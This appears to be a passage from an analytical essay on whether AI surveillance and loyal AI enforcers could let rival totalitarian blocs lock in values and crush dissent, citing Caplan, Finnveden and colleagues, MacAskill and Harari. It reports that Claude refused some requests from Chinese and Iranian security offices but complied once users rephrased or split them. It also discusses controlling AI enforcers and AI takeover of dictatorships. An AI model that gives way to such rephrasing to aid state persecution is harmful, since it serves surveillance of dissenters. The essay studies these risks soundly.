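Caplan thinks new leaders did this largely because freer countries existed. Officials who travelled saw that people elsewhere were richer and happier, and they lost faith in their own system. A government can cut off contact, as North Korea and communist Albania did, but then it cannot borrow foreign ideas and gradually falls behind its rivals. Gibbon and Mokyr valued the neighbouring state as a refuge, whereas Caplan argues that a free neighbour weakens a dictatorship by its example, even if no dissenter crosses the border.

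Caplan thinks the world of George Orwell's *1984*, which three totalitarian powers share, would be more stable than the dictatorships of the twentieth century. The three powers' rulers would see nothing better abroad, and each power would only have to keep up with other stagnant societies. He adds that the more independent countries there are, the greater the chance that one will liberalise and make the rest look bad.

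He gave a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He put the chance at 0.1 per cent if the number of countries did not fall, and at 25 per cent if it fell to one. He acknowledges that these are guesses. The last two figures differ partly by definition, because a world government cannot coexist with two hundred independent states. He gave no figure for two blocs.

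Caplan thought better surveillance would do little to make such governments last, because they could already frighten everyone by jailing a few thousand people a year. He saw the real threat as secret sceptics inside the ruling party, and expected that exposing them might take brain scans or genetic tests. Language models make the need for such tests less convincing, because a party could have a model read everything an official had written in thirty years and look for signs of doubt. The model would probably still miss a sceptic who wrote only what his superiors wanted until he reached the top.

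### Enforcers that do not refuse orders

After monitoring identifies a dissenter, somebody still has to stop or punish him, and the people with that job have often been unreliable. Book dealers in Lyon signed false permits for a commission. More than 300 East German border guards deserted in the first months of the Wall, and armed Stasi officers later let citizens occupy their offices. Harari (2019), in *Why technology favors tyranny*, expects AI to remove this weakness and thinks we should fear it "because it will probably always obey its human masters, and never rebel".

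Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any relevant job at least as well and as cheaply as a person. They divide rebellions into two kinds. In the first, soldiers or police join the rebels or decline to stop them. This could not happen if the government's soldiers, police and administrators were all loyal AI systems. In the second, the rebels win even though the government's supporters resist, which would be implausible if loyal machines far outnumbered people. A general strike would not work either, because the government would not need the strikers.

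Finnveden and colleagues also explain how a government might keep its AI systems loyal. It could put copies of a system through simulated crises, without letting them know which situations were real, and see whether any disobeyed. It could also regularly reset each system to a version it had tested, and have several copies vote on important decisions. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that people currently know less about controlling advanced AI than about controlling humans. They argue that lasting control is feasible, but leave open how likely it is.

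Today's commercial models are not enforcers of this kind. Claude refused some requests from Chinese and Iranian security offices, then complied when users rephrased them or split up the work. But a government that trained its own model would try to remove the refusals, and with them any chance of an enforcer objecting to an order. Using such a model as an enforcer would also end bribery, which has helped dissenters who had no sympathisers in office.

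Finnveden and colleagues consider an extreme case in which a separate AI watches each person. In 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent eight chips that together roughly matched the computing power of a human brain. At that price, watching one person around the clock would cost $87,600 a year, and watching all 16 million East Germans would cost $1.4 trillion. This is far more than it would cost to have a model read what everyone writes. But the price of computing has fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. At that rate, the yearly cost per person would fall to between $292 and $14,600 within ten years. Finnveden and colleagues doubt that a secure government would need to watch people so closely.

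They even doubt that it would need to censor. A government has little reason to care which ideas spread if its population cannot threaten it. A dissenter might then complete all five steps and find many readers at home without changing anything, because those readers would have no soldiers or officials left to win over. Historians care about the survival of dissent in early modern Europe largely because the surviving ideas later changed how people thought and governed.

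### Two sets of locked-in values

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill describes how a government could bring about value lock-in, the permanent dominance of one set of values. The government would write a constitution, train an AGI to enforce it and put that AGI in charge of the machines that did police and military work. It would store copies of the AGI in several places and periodically reload the original to check that later versions still agreed with it. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution. The leaders would not need a perfect system at the start, because if they could secure power for ten years, they could use that time to secure another twenty, and then forty.

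Authors disagree about whether a rival would prevent this. Finnveden and colleagues make their strongest claims about a government with no military or economic equal, or one that most of the world's powers have agreed to set up. MacAskill thinks competition among countries and ideologies is one reason values change, and that a world government would not face that pressure. But he also argues that a single country could lock in its values at home for as long as it kept its share of global power. If defending territory became much easier than attacking it, two powers could remain rivals indefinitely without either being able to force the other to change its values.

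MacAskill does not expect a balance between two AI powers to be the most likely outcome, because he thinks rapid progress in AI would probably leave one country or alliance far ahead of the others. In a February 2026 interview, *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, he and his interviewer discuss why it would be safer for a coalition of democracies to build superintelligence together than for any single actor to build it alone. This safeguard comes from several governments sharing control of one project, so it does not require a hostile power outside the coalition.

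The economist Robin Hanson defends competition more firmly. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a 2022 Overcoming Bias review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, he points out that firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely and still change their values, so an AI that never dies would not necessarily keep its values either. He fears a central power strong enough to limit competition, even one that people create for good reasons, such as giving humanity time to reflect. Two empires would still compete with each other, but if each suppressed every alternative inside its own territory, they would provide very little of the competition Hanson wants.

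Two permanently fixed blocs would also meet Finnveden and colleagues' definition of global value lock-in, which requires only that all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller set than was possible before. Having two different blocs would still be worth something, because one might pursue a line of research that the other banned, and the fashionable errors Hume described would still not spread from one to the other. But a person lives in only one bloc at a time. If one bloc required everyone to practise a religion and the other banned it, the world would contain both believers and unbelievers, but none of them would have had a choice.

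Governments with opposed principles may also use similar methods. Sania and colleagues compared AI systems including the Xinjiang police platform, Russia's Sfera system, American number-plate cameras and British face recognition vans. They found that some features that make authoritarian practices possible appeared in both democracies and autocracies, such as police use of records that other public bodies had collected, although they had expected these features to vary greatly between the two. The study covered only six systems, chosen partly because public information about them existed, so it cannot show how common this is.

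### Sheltering, trading or ignoring each other's critics

A dissenter who wanted to leave one bloc could turn to only one foreign government. That government might welcome an engineer who knew how its rival's surveillance worked, much as Russia took in Snowden, and its own cameras could help protect him by identifying foreign agents. But most dissenters have no secrets to offer, and a government that monitors its own citizens would have reason to be wary of anyone whose criticism applied to both blocs. An exile who exposed one ruler's corruption would be useful to the other, but one who condemned mass surveillance would have no natural host, just as Servetus, who rejected the Trinity, had none among governments that believed in it.

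Rivals have sometimes freed critics by trading them. In December 1976 the Soviet Union released the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky in exchange for Luis Corvalán, the leader of Chile's Communist Party, whom General Pinochet's government had imprisoned. Each man was freed because people on the other side valued him.

Governments can also return each other's critics. After Hitler and Stalin made their pact in 1939, the Soviet police handed several hundred Germans and Austrians over to Germany, including communists who had gone to the Soviet Union for safety. One of them, Margarete Buber-Neumann, went from a Soviet labour camp to the Ravensbrück concentration camp, where she spent almost five years. The Soviets handed her over in 1940, although the two governments had opposite ideologies and would be at war with each other by June 1941.

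Two rivals would want such a deal if sheltering each other's critics hurt each of them more than it helped. Suppose each gains 2 units of advantage from sheltering the other's critics and loses 3 when its own critics find shelter with the other. If both shelter, each ends up 1 unit worse off than if both had sent the exiles home. Both would prefer an agreement to return them, but each could gain 2 by cheating while the other kept its word. Early modern rulers could not trust each other to keep such an agreement, and in Mokyr's account their failure to coordinate saved dissenters.

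AI might solve that problem for them. MacAskill suggests that two countries could make a treaty that their AI systems would enforce, if each could verify that all the military and police AI on both sides was built to follow it. The treaties he has in mind would spare both countries the damage of war or economic conflict, and could do a great deal of good. But the same arrangement could enforce a clause on returning exiles, and sympathetic officials could not quietly let any of them stay.

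If one bloc is free, however, it has little to gain from agreeing to send dissenters back, because a government that tolerates its own critics loses almost nothing when a rival offers them refuge. West Germany, for example, could accept everyone who escaped from the East without worrying about what East Germany might do with West German critics.

Even a free country may turn away a fugitive who arrives at a bad moment. In November 1970 Simas Kudirka, a Lithuanian sailor, jumped from a Soviet ship onto an American coastguard cutter during talks about fishing off Massachusetts. The American officers let Soviet sailors come aboard and take him back. After a public outcry, the United States changed its procedures, and the Soviet Union released him in 1974. If an empire that controlled its press had handed him back, few people would have heard of him.

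### The chance that somebody gets through

An idea might survive even if most dissenters fail, because it may take only one of them to carry it abroad and publish it. Suppose a dissenter has an independent 80 per cent chance of success at each of the five steps. The chance of completing all five is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. If ten dissenters try, and their outcomes are also independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.67¹⁰, or about 0.98.

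If better border checks cut the chance of leaving to 5 per cent, one dissenter's chance of completing all five steps falls to 0.02, and the chance that at least one of ten succeeds falls to 0.19. But with 200 dissenters it returns to 0.98. On average about four of the 200 would get through, so the idea would probably survive while nearly all the people who held it were caught or silenced.

This recovery depends on the border checks failing separately for each person. One human guard may take a bribe and another may not look closely, but a single program that runs every checkpoint will treat the same kind of forged passport the same way each time. In the last row of the table, the 5 per cent is the chance that the program has a flaw anyone can use, and if it has none, nobody gets out.

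| Assumption | One dissenter | At least one of 10 | At least one of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step succeeds 80% of the time | 0.33 | 0.98 | Over 0.99 |
| One step succeeds 5% of the time, separately for each person | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.98 |
| One step succeeds 5% of the time, for everyone or for no one | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

On average, about four in 200 still get through. But that average now combines a 95 per cent chance that nobody gets through with a 5 per cent chance that about 82 do. The second outcome resembles what happened when Hungary opened its border and thousands of East Germans left at once.

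When a surveillance system catches everyone in the same way, having more dissenters barely raises the chance that any escape, but having more independent states does raise it. If two blocs built their systems separately and each system had a 5 per cent chance of a flaw, the chance that at least one did would be about 10 per cent. With twenty states it would be 64 per cent. If the two blocs copied each other's software, the chance might be no higher than 5 per cent.

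The chance of a flaw also grows with time. If each year brought a 5 per cent chance of a flaw, the chance of at least one within twenty years would be 64 per cent. To have even odds of lasting a thousand years without one, a system would need a yearly chance of about 0.07 per cent. Finnveden and colleagues expect that a government would learn from each mistake it noticed, which should make later ones rarer. Hanson's doubts about unchanging values give some reason to think the yearly risk would never fall that low.

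### AI as a tool for dissenters

Dissenters can use AI too. Caplan mentions critics of Orwell who argued that technology had undermined totalitarianism, since photocopiers and fax machines helped people behind the Iron Curtain to learn about the outside world and organise. Open-weight models could be a modern equivalent, letting a few people do work that used to need a publishing house. A dissenter who runs one on her own computer leaves no record with an AI company, and the company cannot ban her. She could use it to translate a banned book, write a program that gets round a new internet block or paraphrase a pamphlet to disguise her style, though paraphrasing gives only partial protection.

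Governments can run the same models on their own machines, as Mali's intelligence service does with phone records. They also have cameras, border posts and police, so dissenters with equally good models would still be at a disadvantage. AI helps dissenters most with writing and distributing text, and does little to get them past a passport gate that recognises their faces.

Each empire might also allow only approved models on computers sold in its territory. Its rival would then have reason to smuggle in or broadcast its own models, much as West German television reached East Germany. Those models would probably favour the rival's official views, but people who could compare two official accounts would be better off than those with only one.

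End-to-end encryption scrambles a message on the sender's phone so that only the recipient's phone can read it. Unless the cipher is broken, a government that intercepts the message cannot use language models to read it. The government can still see who contacted whom, seize a phone, or require software that reads messages before the phone scrambles them. It can also treat the use of encryption as suspicious, as the authorities in Xinjiang did with WhatsApp. An empire that controlled every phone sold in its territory could limit people to encryption that protected their messages from foreign spies but not from their own government.

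### Rulers who lose control of their AI

Harari also argues that AI could make dictators less secure. In SpotMedia's interview *AI is not all good news for dictators*, he calls dictatorships "far more vulnerable to algorithmic takeover than democracies". An AI that learned to manipulate the American president might still face opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors and the press, whereas in a dictatorship it might need to manipulate only one person. This seems to conflict with his warning that AI will probably always obey, unless he means different systems.

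The legal scholar Scott Veitch reaches a similar conclusion about authoritarian states, though he thinks democracies are equally at risk. In *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025), he argues that autonomous AI systems do not fit legal ideas such as intention and responsibility, so no government can hold them to account. That is a problem for courts, but a dictator can shut down a data centre without deciding who was legally responsible. Veitch also argues that once a state uses AI for its basic functions, it may find it very hard to stop, and this point applies better to dictators.

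A ruler who took these warnings seriously might keep human officers to supervise the machines, and some of those officers could refuse orders or take bribes. Dissenters would then regain some of the protection they had lost to automation. If the ruler lost control of the machines, dissenters would not necessarily gain anything. Finnveden and colleagues think that if people fail to align advanced AI with their goals, AI systems that nobody controls will probably end up ruling.

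Finnveden and colleagues are most uncertain about computer security when they consider how much a dominant government would have to control to stay safe from attack. A highly centralised system might be open to attacks that a decentralised world would survive. Two rival empires would each have good reason to look for flaws in the other's machines. An empire that found a flaw shared by all of its rival's border gates could open them all at once, but it would be more likely to save the discovery for a war than to use it to let dissenters out.
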